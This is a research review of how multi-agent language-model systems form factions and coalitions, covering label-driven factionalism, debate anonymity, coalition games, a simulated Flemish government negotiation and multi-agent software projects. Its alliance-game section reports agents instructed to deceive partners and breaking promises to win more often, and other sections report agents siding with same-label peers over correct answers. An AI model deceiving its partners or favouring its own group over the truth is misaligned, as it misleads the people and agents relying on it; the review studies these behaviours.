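Suppose three of six agents are labelled "teal" and three are labelled "coral". Over ten rounds, each agent writes to every other agent four times. Agents copy a same-colour sender's vote three times out of four, and an other-colour sender's vote one time out of four. The 12 arrows between agents of the same colour then have a weight of 0.75, and the 18 arrows between agents of different colours have a weight of 0.25.

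The first test measures same-label preference by dividing the average weight between agents that share a label by the average weight between agents that don't. Here the ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, whereas it would be about 1 if the agents ignored the labels. To check whether luck could explain the ratio, a program reshuffles the labels among the agents many times and recalculates it. Six agents can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random split would match the real one a tenth of the time. A single game this small is weak evidence, but the researchers ran each setting 50 times.

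In the second test, a program first searches, without using the labels, for communities, which are sets of agents more closely linked to one another than to the rest. It then compares these communities with the labels. The match score (adjusted mutual information) is 1 if the two groupings are identical, as they are in the toy graph, and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

If one teal agent trades votes with the corals as if it were one of them, the ratio falls to 1.4, the communities become groups of two and four, and the match score drops to about 0.35. Five of the six agents are still on the side their label suggests, so a moderate score can reflect a real faction with a few defectors.

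Del Giudice and colleagues count a group as factional only if each of the two measures passes two significance tests. Both measures depend on who writes to whom, because two agents that never exchange messages add nothing to the agreement between their two sides. Agents that write mostly to their own side can therefore look factional even if they don't find that side more persuasive.

### The factions follow the label

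Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels. The table gives the range of average match scores across group sizes.

| Labels shown | Compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | Real families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
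| Shuffled family names | Real families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

When the names were false, agents sided with others that had the same false name. In one election, a Qwen model told in its instructions that it was a GPT agent switched its vote to help "present a unified Gpt front". The models had little chance of spotting the error. When asked which family they belonged to, they answered correctly 35% of the time if they had no label, and repeated the false label 78% of the time if they had been given one.

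The factions were just as strong when all model families were the same size, so a numerical majority does not explain them. Gemma seems to have contributed a lot, but no single family explains them either. In groups of nine with equal-sized families, leaving Gemma out lowered the match score from 0.53 to 0.27 in Leader Election and from 0.76 to 0.53 in Exclusion.

### Whether the games really had no stakes

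Del Giudice and colleagues describe the games as having no stakes, which is true of the scoring, but the agents may have thought otherwise. In Exclusion, each agent is told "You WIN the game" if few enough active agents remain, but not whether removed agents win too. An agent could reasonably conclude that it had to survive, and would then need allies. The Leader Election prompt gives the winner sole contact with humans and the job of relaying their orders, so an agent might well care who wins.

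At the start of a game, the label is also the only meaningful difference between peers, so a group that has to make an arbitrary choice may base it on the label. This could explain why meaningless colours produced even clearer factions in Exclusion than family names did. A useful control would give every agent a different colour, so that agents could tell one another apart but would have no group to join.

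### Writing style or label

Models of the same family write alike, so agents might side with peers whose style is familiar. To check this, the researchers calculated how probable each message was according to the receiving agent's own model. Messages from the same family were slightly more probable, but the gap was about the same whether or not the agents saw labels. When the labels were shuffled, the gap still followed the agents' real families.

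They then calculated the probability that each agent's model assigned to repeating a given peer's vote, using the text available to the agent at that point in the game. Agents were about equally likely to repeat votes from their own family and from other families when there were no labels, but with labels they favoured peers that shared their label, even when the label was false.

Together with the shuffled names, this is strong evidence that the label causes the split. But the second measure doesn't isolate the label's direct effect, because by the later rounds the agents' text already includes appeals to group loyalty. In groups of 12, 59% to 62% of Leader Election messages named a model family when agents had true labels, and none did when there were no labels.

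### What the factions cost

The table compares groups without labels to groups with true labels. Tokens are in thousands per game, and the science questions come from a variant in which the group submits its elected leader's answer.

| Task | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
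| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that, across the two games, labelled groups used on average 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The averages for rounds and success leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which almost no group won. Including it would lower the success rates to 81% and 67%, a drop of about the same size.

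False family names also slowed groups down. Colours clearly produce factions, but the researchers do not report how much colours affect a group's speed.

The science questions have correct answers, so an agent has a good reason to back whoever is right. In one hand-picked example, a Qwen agent had the correct answer but voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". A round later it adopted the wrong answer, which became the group's. Groups that elected nobody also counted as wrong, so the lower accuracy combines bad choices of leader with failures to elect one in time, and the published figures do not separate the two.

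### Hiding the labels

The simplest remedy is to hide the labels from agents. The program that runs the system can still record which model is behind each agent, for assigning work and tracing errors. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest showing agents only descriptions of abilities relevant to the task. They did not test this, and it might bring the problem back. If three agents are all described as "good at dialogue", they share a tag again, and agents formed factions even around meaningless tags.

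Hiding names has less effect on results in ordinary debate. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studies a different label, one that marks each answer as the agent's own or a peer's. The anonymous version lists the answers in random order without saying who gave them. In the main experiments, five copies of a model debate, and each reads one peer's answer.

When answers to medical questions were labeled by agent, copies of Qwen2.5-32B that disagreed with their peer switched to its answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time. Without the labels, they switched 51% of the time and kept their own answer 49% of the time. Since the agents were identical, the peer was no more likely to be right. Across five models and four benchmarks, the labels pushed agents toward the peer's answer in 18 of 20 cases.

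Anonymity also made those Qwen agents 64% less likely to abandon a correct answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to abandon a wrong answer for a peer's correct one. Yet overall accuracy barely changed in the three models that Choi and colleagues checked. They argue that there is no reason to expect higher accuracy, because hiding names adds no new evidence about the answer.

Hiding labels may have raised success in one study but not the other because the tasks end differently. These debates finish with a majority vote however divided the agents are, while a group in Leader Election fails if it can't agree in time. The labels also had opposite effects, since knowing which answer was a peer's made agents agree too easily, while family names kept them apart. Hiding labels is therefore more likely to help when a group has to reach agreement itself than when a vote or a judge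 can settle the matter.

Names can also carry useful information. The mixed teams that Pappu and colleagues studied answered more questions correctly when they knew which member was the expert. Choi and colleagues gave one agent the persona of a doctor to test whether anonymity removes this benefit. Anonymity made agents a third less likely to follow either the doctor or a general assistant. The test was inconclusive because the two personas were about equally accurate, so the agents had no reason to prefer the doctor.

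### Personas as labels

Writing teams may have a similar problem even when all the agents run on one model, because personas can mark some agents as alike. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two wrong answers to a question it had already answered correctly, one from a peer with a similar persona and one from a peer with a dissimilar persona. The agent was more likely to switch to the similar peer's answer. This preference nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the persona descriptions, and it was stronger in subjects where the model was less accurate.

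Telling agents to judge arguments only on their logic reduced the bias more than two more elaborate prompts did. This may be the more practical remedy for a team of writing agents, because their personas are meant to make them write differently. But Lei and colleagues did not test creative tasks, and logic is little help in judging which ending is more moving.

### Whether stronger models would do the same

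The agents in the factionalism study ran on small models, and some evidence suggests that larger models react less to a group name alone. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) had 18 models divide ten points between a member of their own arbitrarily named group and an outsider. When the models couldn't keep any points themselves, most strongly favoured their own group, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly.

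The label also mattered much less when agents could keep points for themselves instead of giving them away. Among the models that responded to the label, the typical gap between insider and outsider fell from about six points to two. Agents give up nothing by voting in Leader Election and Exclusion, so those games resemble the version in which labels have the most influence.

However, the stronger models may still join factions that others start. Chen also showed agents an invented history in which each group had favoured its own members. After seeing it, GPT-6 Astra gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other group, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 5.7 more, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave only 0.8 more. In a mixed team, a few agents that respond to labels might be enough to lead the rest to favour their own groups too. Nobody has tested this in a game that requires consensus.

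### What a test on shared writing would need to measure

None of these studies had agents write anything together. Li and colleagues' science-fiction exercise, which has 100 story prompts, would be a reasonable starting point, but it has only three writers, and a test of factions needs at least two groups of two or more. Six writers with two labels would work. The test should run the same writers with no labels, with true labels, with shuffled labels and with a different label for each writer.

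Agreement is harder to measure in a story than in an election because a writer can partly agree with a colleague, for example by borrowing its image of the lighthouse but rejecting its ending. One solution is to have every writer state in each round which ending it supports, which would give the same kind of graph. Readers could separately check whose suggestions reach the final text, since writers might back their own side's ending but still take the best lines from anyone.

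The people or models that rate the stories must not see the labels either. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked judges which of two passages, one by a human author and one by AI, better matched a given literary style. Human judges chose the AI passage 13.7 percentage points more often when it was labeled as the human's than when the labels were correct, and model judges chose it 34.3 points more often.

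The test should also measure diversity across runs, because factions could raise or lower it. Two stubborn camps might keep both the drowning and the rescue under consideration for longer, which would protect the group from premature consensus. But if one family holds the majority in every session and always prefers a rescue, the lighthouse keeper will survive in every run.

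## Coalitions that agents choose: partner games and a negotiated government programme

Agents split into factions over model names even though siding with their own model family earned them nothing. They can also form coalitions because they expect to gain. For example, two writers might agree to back each other's favourite scene so that together they can outvote a third. Three studies from 2026 examine coalitions formed for gain, in question answering, politics and a board game. Only the political study has agents write a shared text.

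### A game of choosing partners

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) models the choice of partners as a hedonic game, in which each agent's preferences depend only on who is in its own group. Every agent belongs to exactly one group and may be its only member.

Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's score for a skill is the highest score among its members, since one expert is enough. The value of a group *S* with *k* members is the average of these highest scores minus a cost of coordination:

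v(S) = average of the highest scores − 0.15 × k^1.3

The members split this value equally, so each gets v(S)/k.

A division of agents into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another group or work alone while all the others stay where they are. The definition assumes that a group cannot refuse an agent that wants to join.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the model with three agents, each strong in a different skill. The table applies their formula to every possible group.

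| Group | Highest scores | Average | Cost | Value | Per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.68, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 | 0.40, 0.65, 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.68, 0.65, 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68, 0.40, 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40, 0.65, 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
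| All three | 0.68, 0.65, 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The paper compares the pair of agents 1 and 2 with the group of all three. Adding agent 3 raises the average by 0.12, because the group now has a logician, but it also raises the cost by 0.26. Three members share what is left, so each gets 0.02 instead of 0.10.

The paper doesn't give the values for agents working alone, which are the highest of all. Any member of a group would gain by leaving, so the only Nash-stable arrangement in this example has no coalitions.

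The equal split is a large part of the reason. Even if coordination carried no penalty, an agent would gain by joining a pair only if the pair scored more than twice what the agent scores alone. No group can average more than 1, so an agent whose own average is above 0.5 can never gain from a partner.

Some games have no stable arrangement. In another of the paper's examples, a strong agent scores 1 on the only skill and a weak agent scores 0.4. Alone, the strong agent gets a payoff of 0.85 and the weak one gets 0.25, while together they get 0.32 each. The weak agent therefore joins the strong one, the strong one leaves, and the weak one follows it again.

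### How stable the groups were

The main experiment used six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from early 2024. For each of 200 questions, the agents started in groups. In every round they said whether they wanted to stay or move, and one of them moved. This continued until nobody wanted to move or 30 rounds had passed, and each group then answered the question by majority vote.

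Guo and colleagues' own method, Coalition-of-Thought, is a five-step prompt. An agent lists the skills in its current group and in the alternative, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates how well each group would perform, considers the effort of coordinating, and states its preference. In the table, consistency is how often an agent makes the same choice when asked again.

| Method | Stable | Consistency | Accuracy |
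|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Asking for a preference directly | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Joining whichever group pays most now | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority of several reasoning attempts | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

"Stable" here means that the agents, when asked, preferred to stay where they were, whether or not the formula favoured staying. The six agents' own averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.72, so by the formula all of them should have worked alone, yet the average group had 2.1 members. In one episode that the paper presents as a success, a GPT-4 agent working alone joined a pair because it expected the group's coverage of the required skills to rise from 0.72 to 0.83. The agent's share, calculated with the formula and the published skill scores, fell from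 0.57 to 0.04.

The agents may have been right to ignore the formula, since group members do not have to divide accuracy among themselves. When Guo and colleagues reduced the cost factor from 0.15 to 0.10, the average group grew to 2.4 members and accuracy rose to 0.83. When they used a factor of 0.20, the average fell to 1.8 members and accuracy fell to 0.76.

### What the guarantee assumes

The paper proves that a stable arrangement exists and that the agents will reach it, under conditions that these agents don't meet. The main condition limits an agent's error, which is how large the difference between two groups must be before the agent reliably picks the better one. The error must be less than half the smallest difference between any two groups an agent might compare. Guo and colleagues put that smallest difference at 0.08, so the error must be below 0.04. They measured errors of 0.14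 to 0.22 and acknowledge that the guarantee does not apply.

The true requirement is probably much stricter. With the published skill scores, the first GPT-4 agent would get 0.182 with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 with one of the Claude agents. These values differ by about 0.003, so the error would have to be below 0.002. The proof also assumes that any move that benefits an agent raises the groups' combined value. This assumption fails when the weak agent follows the strong one, because that move lowers the total from 1.10 to 0.63.

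A second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability instead of a guarantee. For this experiment the minimum is 35%, and the researchers see the much higher observed rate of 73.2% as support for the theory. However, their calculation includes a factor of 0.90 that they estimated from the same episodes. Using the theorem's own minimum for that factor, about 0.38, lowers the minimum probability to roughly 15%, and even random groups were stable more often than that.

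Guo and colleagues also conclude that agents' consistency matters more for stability than how well they choose. Their data can't separate the two, because the methods that made agents more consistent also brought their preferences closer to the formula, with a correlation above 0.99. Consistency also helps an agent pass the stability check almost by definition, since the check consists of asking the agent again.

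### Contented groups and correct answers

Across the six methods, stability and accuracy mostly rose together. They came apart when the researchers changed who was in the team:

| Team, all using Coalition-of-Thought | Stable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 81.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 only | 78.5% | 0.76 |
| Llama only | 62.3% | 0.68 |
| All three models | 73.2% | 0.81 |

The all-Claude team formed the most stable coalitions, but the mixed team gave more correct answers. Copies of one model have little reason to prefer one partner to another, and little to add to one another's answers. Increasing the number of skills from two to five also lowered stability, from 78.4% to 63.5%, and raised accuracy, from 0.74 to 0.89.

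The coordination cost in the formula is an assumption that the researchers tuned to fit their data. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) measured an actual coordination cost in tokens. Its agents could give away their reading budgets, and one became a hub that collected the others' information. Groups that organised themselves used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, twice the budget of a group with a hub designed in advance. The extra tokens went to waiting for the hub and negotiating transfers.

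Agents also choose partners for reasons other than skill. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents with an assigned personality picked partners like themselves less often than chance would predict. Conscientious agents mostly chose vigilant and open partners over other conscientious ones. The reverse happened with family names and colours, possibly because personality, unlike colour, suggests what a partner could contribute. A preference for unlike partners could suit a writing team, but the study does not examine how well the resulting teams work.

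### Three parties write a programme

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates the talks that produced the Flemish government of 2019. Its agents represent the nationalist N-VA, the Christian-democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. The researchers fixed these partners in advance and no party could walk out, so the simulation shows how a coalition writes a text but not how the coalition forms.

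Ordinary models are too neutral and agreeable to defend a party's positions for long, so the researchers trained a copy of the open model Gemma 3 for each party. Each copy learned to prefer answers based on its party's manifesto over answers that were evasive or argued from an opposing ideology. During the talks, a program also gave each agent up to five relevant manifesto passages per turn.

The talks covered 22 policy topics, each in the same way:

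1. Each party states its position.
2. The formateur, who leads coalition talks in Belgium, drafts an interim agreement.
3. The parties name their red lines, point out shared aims and propose compromises, and the formateur revises the draft. The draft goes through four rounds.
4. The formateur writes the final text and judges whether it is a balanced consensus.

The researchers settled on four rounds because further rounds had added little in early trials.

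The formateur runs on N-VA's trained model because the largest party leads the talks by convention, but it is instructed to act as a neutral broker. It also receives a Banzhaf index for each party, which measures how often that party's votes would decide an outcome. In early trials, an untrained model in this role favoured the moderate parties despite having the same figures. Like the editors of the research proposals, the formateur writes the final text and can therefore shape it. The researchers ran no version with a CD&V or Open Vld formateur, so they can't tell how much N-VA gained from having its model as formateur.

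### Measuring each party's influence

A different model, Qwen3.6, traced every provision back to the opening positions and manifestos to find out which parties shaped the text. A party gets three points for a manifesto promise that survives intact and two for one that survives in weakened form. If a provision combines promises from several parties, each party the model identifies as a contributor gets one point. Provisions that aren't in any manifesto score nothing.

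If the final text keeps one N-VA promise intact, weakens one from CD&V, and merges promises from CD&V and Open Vld into another provision, N-VA gets three points, CD&V three and Open Vld one.

The table gives each party's average share of the points over three simulations, next to its share of the coalition's seats.

| | Seats | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 27.1% | 31.8% |
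| Open Vld | 22.9% | 28.2% |

The ranking was the same in all three simulations. Van Mulders and colleagues name N-VA as the winner, but the two smaller parties did better relative to their seats. That would be reasonable in real talks, because the coalition had 70 of 124 seats and needed 63 for a majority, so losing even Open Vld's 16 would have left it short. If every partner is indispensable, each can claim an equal third, and the simulated shares fall between that and the seat shares. However, the simulated parties had no way to threaten to leave.

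The exact shares depend on the scoring of three, two and one points. N-VA drew about three quarters of its score from promises that were left unchanged, while Open Vld relied more on combined provisions. If a combined provision were worth two points, N-VA's lead over Open Vld would shrink. The measure also counts every provision equally, whether it concerns a large budget or a minor rule.

### Comparison with the real agreement

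Qwen3.6 also checked whether each provision appeared in the agreement the real parties signed. The table shows the results by origin, averaged or pooled over the three simulations.

| Origin of the provision | Share of text | Present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto promise, intact | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Manifesto promise, weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
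| Several promises combined | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| Opening position only | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| No source | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
| All provisions | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |

Nearly half of the provisions had at least a partial counterpart in reality. The match was best on education, at 75%, and worst on finance and the budget, at 28%. Many of the provisions without a counterpart contained invented details, such as a target of spending 1.15% of gross national product on education.

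The researchers consider the overall match notable after only four rounds. But the real parties had the same manifestos when they wrote their agreement, so a list of promises copied from those manifestos would also match part of it. Without testing such a list, the researchers can't show that the negotiation added any realism. Gemma 3 also dates from 2025, so its training data may include the agreement or news about it.

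The effect of bargaining should show most clearly in the weakened promises, but these fully matched the real text only a third as often as intact promises did. The simulated parties may have conceded on different points from the real ones, although a weakened promise is also harder to match exactly. More encouragingly, combined provisions did slightly better than intact promises.

The scoring counts a simulated provision that contradicts the real agreement as absent from it, just like an idea that the real parties never discussed. For example, one simulated provision made the means test for social housing voluntary, whereas the real agreement, the Vlaamse Regering's *Regeerakkoord*, introduces a means test both when people register for a home and when they get one.

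The comparison also only checks the simulated text against the real one, so it doesn't measure how much of the real agreement the agents anticipated or whether they gave up the same things. According to The Brussels Times' *New Flemish government emerges after marathon negotiations*, the real talks took 127 days, partly because of uncertainty over whether the far-right Vlaams Belang would join. The negotiators dropped a per-kilometre road charge and a fine for immigrants who failed an integration exam. Checking whether the agents also dropped these measures would be a better test of the bargaining.

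Even a perfect match would not show that the simulated programme is good, since real coalitions can sign bad compromises. No one rated whether the text was clear, consistent or affordable, and no human checked the model's labels. Repeating the labelling changed the share of provisions marked present by at most 0.3 percentage points, but the labels could still be wrong because a model can make the same mistakes each time.

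### Alliances that nobody has to honour

*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) studies alliances that any member can abandon at any time, whereas partners in a government sign an agreement. Four players fight over a small map in a game based on *Risk*. Each has a secret objective, such as controlling two particular regions, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players see only their own territories and adjacent ones.

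On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages. It also receives two support tokens, which place armies on another player's territory. A player can't use the tokens on its own land and loses them if it doesn't spend them, so they are useful to it only for trading. However, giving them away strengthens a rival.

Alliances form when two players share an obstacle. In a sample game record, Green approached Yellow about Red's position in the northeast. Yellow agreed, Green placed two armies on a territory in the southwest, and Yellow prepared an attack from there. The deal suited Yellow, whose secret objective was to control both the northeast and the southwest. If Green also needed the northeast, their interests would diverge as soon as Red was out of the way.

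Humans played 82 games against AI agents. The table compares them with a mixture of AI agents and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the models, playing from the same starting positions.

| | Humans | Mixed AI agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
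| Promises to give support, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

Humans and agents differed most in the support they promised and received. Humans promised almost none but received more than the agents did, while the agents promised more than they received. Agents also agreed to nearly everything, much like the debaters that give in to one another too easily.

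The difference in reliability is less certain. The margins of error for humans and the mixed agents overlap, and the claim in the ICML 2026 abstract of *Cooperate to Compete* covers only the best human players and the best model. A broken promise also isn't always a betrayal. The researchers checked only whether players later did what they had agreed to, and events on the map may have made that pointless or impossible.

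The mixed agents rarely attacked the players they negotiated with. Humans and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often attacked the players they talked to, so not all models keep allies and targets apart.

### Loyalty and winning

The researchers then gave one agent in each game an extra instruction and ran 162 games per version. They used a model to judge how often that agent deceived its partners.

| Instruction | Games won | Promises kept | Negotiations with deception |
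|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| Don't negotiate | 12.3% | – | – |
| Keep one partner throughout | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
| Press for better terms | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Seek support | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

An agent that had to keep one partner became more honest and reliable. It also won less often, but that drop could be due to chance. The other four changes in win rate are individually significant at the usual threshold (p-values from 0.013 to 0.041), but none would be after a simple correction for running five tests. The evidence that alliances help a player is still fairly good, because the agent that couldn't negotiate won only about half as often.

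A win rate can't show whether deception helps or harms a group. Exactly one of the four players wins each game, so if all of them became equally skilled liars, each would still win a quarter of the time on average. The game also produces nothing whose quality could be judged.

### Vote trading between writers

In a writing team, a reliable alliance could make the text worse. Suppose three agents vote on each part of the lighthouse story. Agent A wants to open with a long storm, which B and C consider dull. Agent B wants to end with the keeper waking up to find it was all a dream, which A and C consider a cheat. Without a deal, both ideas lose two to one. If A and B promise to vote for each other's ideas, both ideas win, and the story gets an opening and an ending that most of the agents thought were bad.

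If the team votes on the opening first, A already has its storm when it votes on the ending, and it can improve the story by breaking its promise to vote for the dream. An agent that keeps its word, which makes it a good ally, would then complete a bad trade, unless the team votes on the whole draft at once or keeps the votes secret so that neither side can check whether the other kept its promise.

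## One shared project: agents building a game, and agents given contradictory orders

In the simulated coalition talks, the parties took turns revising one text, and the formateur decided what went into it. In a large software project, many agents may change the same work at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on this with groups of Claude models. In one, up to 80 agents built a single game. In another, three agents had orders that contradicted one another.

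### Twelve hours to build a game

Anthropic told teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and each team shared a forum and a repository, which stored the project's files and their history. Each team ran for 12 hours on one of five models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Sonnet 5.

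The prompt set one of three forms of organisation. In the basic version, the agents were to form teams and work together. The second version specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The third made one agent the CEO, and the others were to take assignments from it.

On such projects, an agent usually works on its own copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the shared version. If two pull requests change the same lines differently, someone has to reconcile them before both can be merged. The merged fraction is the share of a team's pull requests that are merged.

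Anthropic also measured code sharing, which is how much of the files an agent works on comes from other agents. If *p* is the share of a file that the agent wrote, its code sharing for that file is 1 − *p*. The agent's overall score is an average over its files, weighted by *p*:

code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

An agent that wrote all of the combat file and half of the map file scores (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.17. The formula doesn't account for file length. If the combat file has 20 lines and the map file has 5,000, the agent still scores 0.17, even though nearly all of its work is in a shared file. An agent that only adds a few lines to other agents' files scores close to 1.

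The models fell into three groups:

- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. Teams of 80 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, or 11 to 12 per agent. Many of these conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but the median agent had written almost everything in its own files, so there was little to conflict over.
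- Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Their sharing was high only by comparison, since Anthropic describes it as low for all five models.

Conflicting changes are also common outside the lab. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) tried to merge 747 pairs of overlapping pull requests by coding agents. The edits clashed in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. Anthropic's teams each used one model, so they may have had an easier task than mixed teams would.

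### Better teamwork, equally poor games

All the games were bad, under all three forms of organisation. They ran at a speed people could not follow, their interfaces were baffling and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic concludes that the models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction.

Sonnet 5's results show that sharing files and merging changes is not enough to produce a good game, but not that coordination is irrelevant to quality. Anthropic reports no ratings that would show whether one poor game was better than another, and no game built by a single agent. If a single agent's game were equally confusing, the likely cause would be taste, whereas a clearer game would mean the teamwork was the problem.

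The merged fraction is also a weak measure of progress, because a clean merge only means that the edits did not clash as text. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to catch programs that break after such a merge. The form of code may give it some protection from disagreements within a team, but a working game can still be dull or unpleasant to play, and automatic tests of this kind would not detect that.

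Using agents as play-testers may also have contributed to the problem. A language model processes a screen of text almost at once, so an agent tester might not notice that the text moves too fast for a person. This is only a guess, but repeating the project with human testers could check it.

### Dividing the work in advance

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict by dividing ownership of the files. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for this approach on smaller projects. The researchers gave teams of one to five agents 20 programming subtasks, either assigning the subtasks beforehand or letting the agents choose their own as they worked.

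Teams with assigned subtasks had a median speed of 1.36 times that of a single agent. Teams that organised themselves were slower than a single agent, with a median of 0.88 times its speed. Their median number of failed tests during the work was 19, compared with 4. Agents in these teams overwrote one another's files, edited the same file at the same time, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready.

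Dividing the work has its own cost, because everyone has to wait for the slowest agent. The median wait per round was 2.64 seconds with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds without. It also helps only when the work can be divided. Mieczkowski and colleagues compare their teams with Amdahl's law, which gives the greatest possible speedup for *n* workers when a share *p* of the work can go on in parallel:

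speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Five agents could finish up to 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work were parallel, which might be roughly true of a game with separate towns and dungeons. They could finish at most 1.2 times as fast if only 20% were parallel, which is closer to the situation for a story in which each chapter depends on the one before.

Mathematical work can be very well suited to division among agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The team had 60 statements to prove and a shared database for claiming tasks, and a program checked every proof. In an earlier proof, agents had kept each statement in a separate file to avoid editing the same files.

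The proof also bears on why a CEO made so little difference to the games. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's experiments, argues that the CEO was only a title in a prompt, with no power to cancel work, control a budget or keep the official list of tasks. But the proof team succeeded with a lead who also got the position from a prompt. The newer model, the database and the 47 intermediate results the team started with all helped, so the two cases aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a nominal leader can be enough when the work divides cleanly and a program can check whether each part is right.

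Teams also did well on another of Anthropic's tasks, in which agents did not have to build on one another's work. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings on a forum. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each told where to look, found 21 using 6.5 million. Much of the team's advantage came from being free to look elsewhere, since about half of the flaws it found were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Excluding those flaws, the team found roughly five per million tokens and the independent agents three, which Anthropic considers comparable.

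### Agents that make the same choice

In an early trial of the game experiment, 30 agents started work at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop". Agents can thus get in one another's way without disagreeing, because they make similar choices.

Anthropic found something similar in a writers' workshop, where agents wrote short fiction and criticised one another's work. Although the agents had no guidance on what to write about, several of them, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

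Anthropic calls these failures of conformity. In people, conformity usually means giving in to a group, but the branch names and titles probably came from habits the agents shared before they interacted. Cui and colleagues found the same problem among isolated writers. It reduces diversity within a session, and across runs if the same title recurs.

Without a count, the title is weak evidence of how strong the habit is. In a group of 30, a title that each agent independently chooses 5% of the time would appear at least twice in about 45% of sessions, though even 5% would be a strong preference given how many titles are possible. Two stories with the same title could also have different plots.

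Letting agents talk doesn't necessarily solve this. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive, more than half built a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have used the forum to learn from one another's mistakes, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

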